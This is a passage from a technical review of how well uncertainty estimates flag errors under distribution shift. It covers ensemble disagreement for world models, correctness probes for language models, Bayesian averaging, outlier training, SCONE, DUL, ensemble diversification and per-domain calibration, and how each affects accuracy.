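A world model is a network that predicts how a situation will change after an action, so that a robot can plan ahead. Its errors are harmful because a planner may choose an action precisely when the model is wrong about it. Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, tested whether disagreement among five predictors reveals such errors for a simulated running robot called Cheetah. The predictors were trained from different seeds and forecast the results of the same actions from the same starting points.

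The rank correlation between the five predictors' disagreement and forecast error was 0.678 when the actions came from a policy trained for the task, but 0.027, indistinguishable from zero, when the actions were random. In a further test, Vakalis varied the starting situation and the later actions separately. The correlation weakened as either moved away from the training data, so the estimate failed where a planner would most need a warning. One possible reason is that all five predictors used the same frozen image network, so they could share errors from its features.

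An obvious remedy is to add a measure of distance from the training data. Vakalis weighted disagreement and distance equally, which slightly improved the ranking for the original five predictors. Vakalis then applied the same rule to two other families of world model.

| Rank correlation with forecast error | TD-MPC2 | LeWorldModel |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement alone | 0.776 | 0.417 |
| Disagreement and distance combined | 0.756 | 0.388 |
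| Distance alone | 0.521 | 0.140 |

The combination was slightly worse than disagreement alone both times, so a correction tuned on one kind of model may not suit another. Disagreement did well here, but these correlations pool cases at various distances from the training data, so some of its success may come from separating near cases from far ones. All of these results are for one robot and one task.

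Disagreement can also be a weak signal when the models differ a great deal, because two models can describe an image very differently and still both support the right label. In *Predicting Multi-View Rashomon Representation*, Ma, Han and colleagues (2026) compared vision foundation models trained with different methods. For each image, they found the 50 nearest reference images according to each model's features, and counted a small overlap as disagreement. Across nine datasets, the rank correlation (Kendall's measure) between this disagreement and the loss of a classifier built on one of the models averaged 0.18. Ignoring ties, this means that for two images picked at random, the one with more disagreement has the higher loss about 59% of the time.

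### Probes for language models

Training several large language models just to compare them takes a lot of compute. Training a probe takes less. A probe is a small model that uses a language model's internal activations to predict whether its answer is correct. Because a probe has its own training data, it can fail on questions unlike those it was trained on, even when the language model does not.

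Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, trained more than 2,000 probes to measure this. Their framework, ProbeDrift, keeps the test questions fixed and makes the probe's training data less and less similar to them. It scores how well a probe ranks unreliable answers, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. These are the scores of one of the best probes on Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024:

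| Training data for the probe | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as the test | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Several other datasets, from the same and different tasks | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| One other dataset from the same task | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| Several datasets from a different task | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| One dataset from a different task | 0.32 | 0.04 |

Good results on familiar data did not predict which probes would work on shifted data. A probe of the same design that read the model's last layer instead of a middle one scored 0.54 on short answers when trained on the same dataset, but −0.14 when trained on several datasets from a different task. Simple probes trained on each dataset separately still worked, so the activations still contained information about correctness, but the way they encoded it changed between datasets.

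A much simpler estimate, the probability that the language model assigns to its own answer, scored 0.57 on short answers in every row. Stacey and colleagues use it in a back-off method that relies on the probe for familiar questions and on the answer's probability for unfamiliar ones. This method scored 0.66 in the first row, 0.61 in the second and 0.57 in the rest. It didn't help with long answers because their probability was no better than chance as an estimate.

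The score for the answer's probability had to stay at 0.57, because it involves no probe and the language model and test questions never changed. The experiment shows that probes depend heavily on their own training data, but not how well the answer's probability would work on questions unlike anything the language model had learned from. The drop for probes also depends partly on how the answers are graded. When another language model graded them, the probe in the table kept 71% of its score after training on several datasets from a different task, compared with 56% under the standard grading.

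### When an estimate can flag errors

One way to judge how useful agreement between networks is for predicting an error rate is to count the labels needed to do equally well. An accuracy p estimated from n randomly chosen labelled inputs has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). On satellite images, the line method had an average error of 1.3 points, and matching that would take about 340 labels if the model is 90% accurate and 940 if it is 50% accurate. On the tissue slides, where agreement did not follow a line, about 50 labels would have done at least as well as the method. So agreement can save a lot of labelling when it follows a line and nobody suspects a spurious cue, but otherwise a small labelled sample is safer.

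Uncertainty estimates used to flag individual errors need to be tested on labelled examples of the shift in question, scored separately from familiar data. Passing this test for one shift is weak evidence that they will pass for another. The ImageNet results make it reasonable to expect them to pass when a network has trained on varied images and the shift mainly degrades image quality. There is much less reason to expect this when the networks share a pretrained component, when a probe has trained on a different task, or when a planner moves far from recorded behaviour.

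When the true labels are unavailable, high disagreement between networks is more informative about their errors than low disagreement. If two networks give different labels to an input with one right answer, at least one of them is wrong, so their average error rate is at least half their disagreement rate. This holds under any shift, whether or not the networks are calibrated. Low disagreement does not guarantee low error, because networks that rely on the same shortcut can give the same wrong answer.

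## Whether improving one improves or harms the other

Changing how a network trains to improve its uncertainty estimates on shifted data may also change which labels it predicts. Studies published between 2021 and 2024 reported effects on accuracy ranging from large losses to large gains. Most of their networks are small by 2026 standards, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest, but the reasons for the losses and gains are still useful.

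### Near-exact Bayesian averaging on corrupted images

Approximating Bayesian model averaging more closely than an ensemble does can fail to improve accuracy and warnings under shift, although it ought to improve both. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) investigates why. The study used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow sampling method that gives an accurate picture of the posterior for small networks, and compared it with ordinary training, which looks for the single most probable setting of the weights.

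A Bayesian ResNet-20 was over 5 percentage points more accurate than an ordinary one on unaltered CIFAR-10 images. But on the most strongly pixelated images, it was 44% accurate, compared with 69% for the ordinary network.

MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, gives the simplest illustration of the cause. Its corner pixels are always black, with a value of zero. A fully connected network multiplies each pixel by a weight, so the weights for the corner pixels do not affect its output on the training images, and the images carry no information about them. The posterior for these weights is therefore the same as the prior, the distribution assumed before training, and each network in the Bayesian average has random weights there. Ordinary training penalises large weights, so it moves these weights to zero. The difference affects predictions only when the corners are not black, such as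 when noise turns them grey.

Suppose noise gives 100 of these pixels a value of 0.5 each, and the prior for each weight has mean zero and standard deviation s. The pixels then add a random amount to a neuron's input, with standard deviation 0.5 × √100 × s = 5s. These amounts average to zero over the sampled networks, so in a linear model the averaged prediction would stay the same. But a neuron that outputs max(z, 0) discards the negative amounts when its input z is otherwise zero. Its average output therefore rises to about 2s, whereas the same noise adds nothing in the ordinary network.

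Izmailov and colleagues prove that the problem affects any direction in which the training inputs do not vary, such as a fixed relation between neighbouring pixels. In convolutional networks, which apply the same weights to every small patch of an image, it arises from directions in which the patches do not vary. To test this, they added noise to MNIST images along the 50 directions with the least variation and, separately, along the 50 with the most. The Bayesian network was much less robust than the ordinary one to noise along the low-variation directions and about equally robust to noise along the high-variation ones. This fits the results on corrupted images, where noise did the most damage and rotating or shifting the digits did little.

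The problem also occurs with data from new sources. Bayesian convolutional networks trained on MNIST were nearly 20 percentage points less accurate than ordinary networks when tested on house numbers. Bayesian networks trained on CIFAR-10 did better than a single ordinary network on STL-10, a collection of photographs that shares nine classes with CIFAR-10, but worse than an ensemble of ten.

The ensemble is less vulnerable because ordinary training, with a penalty on large weights, brings each member's unused weights close to zero. Without the penalty, those weights would stay at their random starting values, which is the case Young's theorem on leftover disagreement covers. So a method can do well under distribution shift because it departs from exact Bayesian averaging.

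The Bayesian network represents a real gap in the data, since nothing in MNIST determines what a bright corner means. The weak point is the prior, which treats a bright corner as no less relevant than a stroke in the middle of the image. Izmailov and colleagues therefore propose a different prior for the first layer, called EmpCov, with covariance

αΣ + εI

Here Σ is the covariance of the training inputs, α sets the overall scale, I is the identity matrix and ε is a small constant. In a direction where the training inputs don't vary, the prior variance is only ε. This shrinks the random amount in the example above from 5s to 5√ε.

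EmpCov made the Bayesian networks more accurate on most corruptions and brought them roughly level with ensembles, especially on new sources of data. But on CIFAR-10 images with altered contrast, the Bayesian network was still less accurate than a single ordinary network, and convolutional networks on MNIST needed a second special prior. All the tests used small networks because sampling takes hours on eight processors even for these.

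### Training networks to be uncertain about outliers

A more common way to get better warnings is to train the network on examples it should reject. These are images from other classes, and the network is trained to give every known label the same probability on them. *The Best of Both Worlds* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2024) found that this can make the network much worse at labelling familiar objects in noisy images.

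One paper trained networks on CIFAR-10 and used shrunken ImageNet pictures as outliers. At a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, a network trained without outliers also accepted 42.0% of images from unknown classes. Training on outliers reduced this to 6.6% and hardly changed accuracy on clean images. But on images with what the paper calls slight noise, accuracy fell by about 15 points, from 87.4% to 72.6%. On a set of 200 ImageNet classes, the loss was at most about 1.5 points for any method tested.

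Zhang and colleagues call this the "sensitive-robust dilemma" and express it as a lower bound, their Theorem 1:

L_cov ≥ C − √2 × E[√(L_det − ln K)] − 2d

L_cov is the expected logarithmic loss on covariate-shifted inputs, such as noisy pictures of known classes. L_det is the detection loss on an input from an unknown class, and E is the average over such inputs. With K known labels, L_det reaches its minimum of ln K when the network gives each label the same probability. As detection improves, the middle term shrinks to zero, which raises the lower limit on L_cov. The quantity d measures how differently the available networks can behave on the two kinds of input, and C is a constant that does not depend on the trained network.

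The theorem shows that if a network has to treat noisy cats and unfamiliar objects alike, making it uncertain about the objects also makes it uncertain about the cats. It does not show that the network will mislabel the cats. With ten labels, a network that gives the right one a probability of 11% and each of the others about 9.9% is always right, even though its logarithmic loss is high, at 2.21 nats.

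The conflict also disappears when d is large. Suppose that one of the available networks labels every noisy image correctly and with complete confidence, and is completely uncertain about every unknown class. For this network, L_cov and the middle term are both zero, so the theorem requires 2d to be at least C. The lower limit for every network is then zero or less, so it rules nothing out. The theorem therefore describes a conflict for networks that cannot tell the two kinds of shift apart, but does not show that the two goals are incompatible. Zhang and colleagues argue for a small d because unknown classes are diverse and some of their images closely resemble familiar ones.

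The increase in error also depends on how much weight the outlier term is given in training. In a separate test, a weight of 0.0005 reduced the share of accepted outliers from 35.2% to 8.4%, while the error on noisy images rose from 9.6% to 13.6%. A weight a thousand times larger reduced the share of accepted outliers only a little more, to 5.6%, but raised the error to 18.5%. For a related method, the smallest weight tested improved detection without increasing the error. A small weight may therefore provide most of the improvement in detection with only a modest increase in error.

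### SCONE and the trade-off between the two

SCONE (Bai et al., 2023) improves generalisation but loses some detection performance. It trains on "wild" data, the unlabelled images that a system encounters in use. In the main experiment, half of the wild images were noisy CIFAR-10 pictures, a tenth were house numbers and the rest were ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures.

An earlier method, WOODS, trains a network to reject as much of this mixture as possible while still accepting and correctly labelling the ordinary training images. The noisy pictures, like the house numbers, are unlabelled, so the network learns to reject both. When the mixture contained no noisy pictures, WOODS labelled 76.4% of noisy test images correctly, slightly more than ordinary training did. When half of the mixture was noisy, the figure fell to 52.8%, because the network had been trained to treat familiar objects as outliers.

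Both methods decide what to reject by a score called energy:

E(x) = −ln Σₖ exp(fₖ(x))

where fₖ(x) is the network's raw score for label k. Energy is low when at least one label has a high score, and the network rejects inputs with energy above zero. SCONE requires ordinary training images to have energy below a negative limit η. This extra margin also lowers the energy of images similar to them, including noisy ones, and raises the score of the correct label.

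| Training | Accuracy on noisy images | House numbers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, without wild data | 75.1% | 35.6% |
| Wild data, no margin (WOODS) | 52.8% | 2.1% |
| Wild data, η = −2 | 58.5% | 3.2% |
| Wild data, η = −10 | 84.7% | 10.9% |
| Wild data, η = −20 | 84.6% | 19.0% |

A margin of 10 gives much higher accuracy than WOODS but somewhat worse detection, and it improves on ordinary training in both. A larger margin only makes detection worse.

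Bai and colleagues also prove, for a simplified two-class case, that a large enough margin guarantees correct labels if each shifted input lies within a distance δ of a familiar input with the same label. Distance is measured between the features that the classifier uses. If the classifier's output changes by at most L per unit of distance, the margin is large enough when η < −ln 2 − Lδ/2. Noisy pictures may well lie close to clean ones. But if the features mostly encode jackets, a picture of person A in B's jacket lies close to pictures of B, and a larger margin would only strengthen the wrong answer.

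SCONE's joint gain also relied on unlabelled examples of the same noise and house numbers that appeared in the test. In the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, which used shrunken ImageNet pictures as outliers, SCONE was 8.6 points less accurate on noisy images than ordinary training. The different training data are a likely reason.

### Separating the warning from the prediction

Zhang and colleagues' method, DUL, avoids lowering the network's confidence on outliers. Its network outputs a Dirichlet distribution, which describes how plausible each possible set of label probabilities is. For two labels, a Dirichlet distribution with parameters 90 and 10 gives the first label an average probability of 90%, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. Parameters of 9 and 1 give the same prediction with more uncertainty, because the average is still 90% but the standard deviation is 9 points.

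DUL starts from a trained network and increases this spread on outliers while keeping the averaged prediction close to what it was before. A large spread then serves as a warning, so the network may flag a noisy image of a cat and still label it correctly.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on noisy images | Unknown classes accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.4% | 42.0% |
| Equal probabilities on outliers | 72.6% | 6.6% |
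| High energy on outliers | 79.0% | 3.6% |
| SCONE | 78.8% | 7.0% |
| DUL | 88.0% | 5.9% |

DUL detected unknown classes about as well as most competing methods, without losing accuracy compared with ordinary training. It gained less than one point of accuracy both here and on the 200 ImageNet classes, so the results show that better detection need not harm generalisation, but not that one improves the other.

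The method makes the uncertainty harder to interpret. It raises the part due to unfamiliarity while total uncertainty stays fixed, so the estimate of aleatoric uncertainty, the part due to ambiguity in the data, has to fall. Zhang and colleagues confirm this on images of textures. The textures are no less ambiguous than before, so the two parts no longer describe what their names suggest. The network's ordinary confidence on an unknown object also stays as high as before, so users have to check the separate warning that the object is unfamiliar.

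### Training networks to disagree

Methods that train an ensemble to disagree try to improve both abilities through the features that its members use. Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, first train one network in the ordinary way. They then train a second to fit the same labelled data while giving different answers on a set of unlabelled OOD images. For two labels, A and B, each unlabelled image adds the penalty

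−ln(p₁(A) p₂(B) + p₁(B) p₂(A))

where p₁ and p₂ are the two networks' probabilities. Suppose the first network has learned the colour rule and gives a blue circle a 99% probability of being "B". If the second network does the same, the penalty is 3.92. If it gives "A" 99%, the penalty is only 0.02.

Four rules fit the diagonal dataset, but only the shape rule contradicts the colour rule on both blue circles and red squares, so minimising the penalty leads the second network to the shape rule. Pagliardini and colleagues prove this for unlabelled data that include the unseen combinations equally often. DivDis, which Yoonho Lee, Huaxiu Yao and Chelsea Finn introduced in 2022, instead minimises the mutual information between the networks' predictions on unlabelled data. The colour and shape rules minimise it when all four combinations are equally common, because knowing one rule's prediction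 then gives no information about the other's.

In one experiment, each digit had its own colour in the training data but a random colour in the test data. An ordinary network got 12.3% right, while the better of two networks trained to disagree got 90.2%. On tissue slides from a new hospital, training networks to disagree raised accuracy from 80.3% to 93.1% when the unlabelled slides came from that hospital, and to 88.8% when they came from a different one. On pictures of household items in a new style, it gave no clear gain for a single network.

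The digit score is for one chosen network, and engineers need labels or other knowledge to choose it. This choice can affect accuracy. In a later test of DivDis on Waterbirds, the averaged ensemble got 78.3% right in the worst group of images, while the best single member, chosen using the correct labels, got 87.2%.

Pagliardini and colleagues also report that their method made ensembles less confident on unfamiliar images. They trained ensembles to classify five CIFAR-10 classes and to disagree on the other five, then tested them on CIFAR-100. Most of the resulting probabilities were below 0.7, whereas an ordinary ensemble often gave more than 0.9. Accuracy on familiar images fell from 92.0% to 91.2%. However, the paper's improvement in generalisation came from different trained ensembles.

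### Disagreement at the scale of ImageNet

*Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (Rubinstein, Scimeca et al., 2024) adapted the disagreement loss to ImageNet. Its method, SED, needs no separate OOD images. It encourages networks to disagree on training images that are hard for the ensemble, with more weight on the harder ones. To save computation, it compares only two randomly chosen members at each step and trains only the last two layers of a large pretrained network.

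An SED ensemble of 50 networks scored 50.6% on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that ordinary networks get wrong. A single network scored 37.9%, and an ensemble of 50 networks trained with varied settings, such as different learning rates, scored 42.5%. On ImageNet-R, which contains drawings and other renditions, the SED ensemble scored 53.8%, the single network 44.7% and the varied-settings ensemble 48.5%.

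For detection, Rubinstein and colleagues introduced a predictive diversity score, which takes the highest probability that any member gives each label and adds these up over all labels. The formula in the paper also divides by the number of labels, which does not change the ranking. If the members agree exactly, the sum is 1. For person A in B's jacket, the sum for the face model and the jacket model is 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8. If five members each predict a different label with complete confidence, the sum is 5.

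With this score, SED ensembles of five were the best detectors in the main comparison. However, different ensembles were best at detecting corrupted images and unknown classes:

| | Best at detecting corrupted images | Best at detecting unknown classes |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images | 1.0% | 82.9% |
| Different labels per ordinary image | 5.00 | 1.36 |
| Different labels per shifted image | 5.00 (mild corruption) | 4.11 (OpenImages) |
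| AUROC | 0.681 | 0.941 |
| AUROC of a single network | 0.615 | 0.909 |

The ensemble that best detected corrupted images was useless as a classifier, because its five members gave five different labels to practically every image, including ordinary ones. It detected corruption only because its diversity score was slightly higher on corrupted images (4.16) than on ordinary ones (3.98). Disagreement no longer indicated missing knowledge, since the members disagreed even about images like those they had trained on. Mutual information, the usual measure of epistemic uncertainty, was also a poor detector for SED ensembles, with AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.59.

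The detector of unknown classes is more practical. It improved detection but lost 2.5 points of accuracy on ordinary images, where a single network scored 85.4%. The paper does not show that one trained SED ensemble achieved both the better detection and the higher accuracy on ImageNet-A. Ensembles with 50 members had the highest accuracy on ImageNet-A, but their listed detection scores were slightly below those of a single network.

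The simpler method, training five ensemble members with varied settings, gave the clearest joint gain. Accuracy rose from 37.9% to 39.9% on ImageNet-A, and AUROC rose from 0.615 to 0.642 for mild corruption and from 0.909 to 0.923 for unknown classes. Accuracy on ordinary images did not fall. These gains are small, but engineers can get them without deciding how much disagreement to impose between members.

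Combining models can even correct errors that every member makes, provided the members make different errors. Suppose the right label is A. One model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5. Both models choose the wrong label, but their average favours A, with 0.4 against 0.3 for each of the others. *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-Distribution Generalization* reports many such corrections on shifted data for a related method, which averages the weights of a pretrained network and its fine-tuned version.

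### Calibration in several domains at once

In *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*, Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021) connect generalisation with calibration, which concerns predictive uncertainty as a whole. They assume the training data come from several known domains, such as different hospitals, and require a classifier to be calibrated in each.

Suppose the shape of a digit indicates the right label 75% of the time in each of two training domains, while its colour does so 80% of the time in the first and 90% in the second. If the domains are equally large, a classifier that relies on colour and reports 85% confidence is calibrated on the combined data, but it is overconfident in the first domain and underconfident in the second. A classifier that relies on shape and reports 75% is calibrated in both. In a new domain where colour is right only 10% of the time, the colour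 classifier's accuracy falls to 10%, while the shape classifier's stays at 75%.

The formal condition is that, for every confidence level α and every training domain e,

P(Y = 1 | f(X) = α, domain e) = α

where f(X) is the classifier's output and Y the label. Among inputs with the same output, the label then has the same probability in every domain, which is how Wald and colleagues define being free of spurious correlations.

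A classifier that is calibrated in its training domains may not be calibrated in a new one, but Theorem 1 gives conditions that guarantee it will be. The theorem assumes a linear classifier, unlimited data from each training domain, features that are normally distributed for each label, and a label that is equally common in all domains. Some features relate to the label in the same way everywhere, while d others are spurious and vary between domains. If the classifier is calibrated on more than 2d training domains that differ enough from one another, it gives every spurious feature a weight of zero. With five spurious features, this requires at least eleven training domains, such as hospitals.

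A diagonal dataset does not meet these conditions if colour and shape coincide in every domain, because both rules are then perfectly calibrated in all of them.

Wald and colleagues fine-tuned the top layers of existing networks with a penalty for miscalibration in each training domain. On tissue slides from a new hospital, accuracy rose from 66.7% to 75.8%. For land use in satellite images, accuracy in the worst region rose from 32.6% to 44.2%. The final accuracy on the slides is not comparable with that in the *Agree to Disagree* experiments, which started from a much higher 80.3%.

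About half of the accuracy gain on tissue slides may come simply from moving the threshold at which the classifier switches from "healthy" to "tumour". Rescaling the finished network's confidence with a single increasing function was enough to raise accuracy to 71.2%. Such a function cannot change which slides look most suspicious, so it must have raised accuracy by moving the threshold. The rest of the gain required changes to the network itself.

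These results are compatible with Wenzel and colleagues' finding that calibration on familiar data did not predict OOD accuracy, because that study measured calibration on one training distribution, where the colour classifier in the example would be well calibrated. Wald and colleagues say their theory motivates the method but does not fully justify it. *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (2024) studies the same link between calibration and OOD generalisation, using a stricter notion of calibration that applies within many subgroups.

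### Sorting the results by shift and objective

The table compares each method with ordinary training in the same study.

| Method | What it optimises | Shift in the test | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-exact Bayesian averaging | Match to the posterior | Strong pixelation | −25 |
| Training on outliers | Equal probabilities on unknown classes | Noise | −14.8 |
| DUL | Spread on unknown classes, with predictions held fixed | Noise | +0.7 |
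| SCONE | Rejection of wild data, with a margin for familiar images | Noise, also in the wild data | +9.6 |
| *Agree to Disagree* | Disagreement on unlabelled slides | New hospital | +12.8 |
| SED, 50 members | Disagreement on hard training images | Natural photographs (ImageNet-A) | +12.7 |
| Calibration by domain | Calibration in each training hospital | New hospital | +9.1 |

A method's objective explains more of the results than the kind of shift does. One study tested training on outliers and DUL on the same noisy images. Training on outliers lost almost 15 percentage points of accuracy and DUL lost none, so the kind of shift cannot be the only explanation. Accuracy fell when a method made predictions less certain or more random on inputs that still had a correct label. It held up when the method protected those predictions, and rose when the method steered networks towards other features.

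Extra information also contributed to several of the gains. SCONE and *Agree to Disagree* used unlabelled images from the test conditions, and calibration by domain required knowing which hospital each slide came from. These methods therefore had some information about what would change, unlike the near-exact Bayesian network. SED is the exception, as it used only ordinary ImageNet training images.

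The kind of shift still affects how much a method can help. SED's 50-member ensembles gained over 12 points on ImageNet-A but only about 0.3 on mildly corrupted images. *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* gives a partial explanation. It splits the expected error into several terms and finds that averaging weights works when variance, the part that differs between trained models, is the largest term. According to the paper, this happens when the input distribution changes. Averaging does much less to reduce errors that all the models share.

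The studies seem to disagree partly because they measure different things. In outlier training, generalisation conflicts with detecting unknown classes, and Li and colleagues had already argued that detection differs from epistemic uncertainty. Of the two methods that lost accuracy, only Bayesian averaging tries to represent epistemic uncertainty, and changing the prior recovered much of the accuracy it lost.

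Sorting the results this way accounts for which are positive and which are negative, but only after the fact and across studies with different networks and data. A direct test would vary the objective and the shift on the same networks, then measure both accuracy and uncertainty on each trained model. Choosing one ensemble for its accuracy and another for its detection score would not be enough, because the one chosen for detection can label only 1% of ordinary images correctly.
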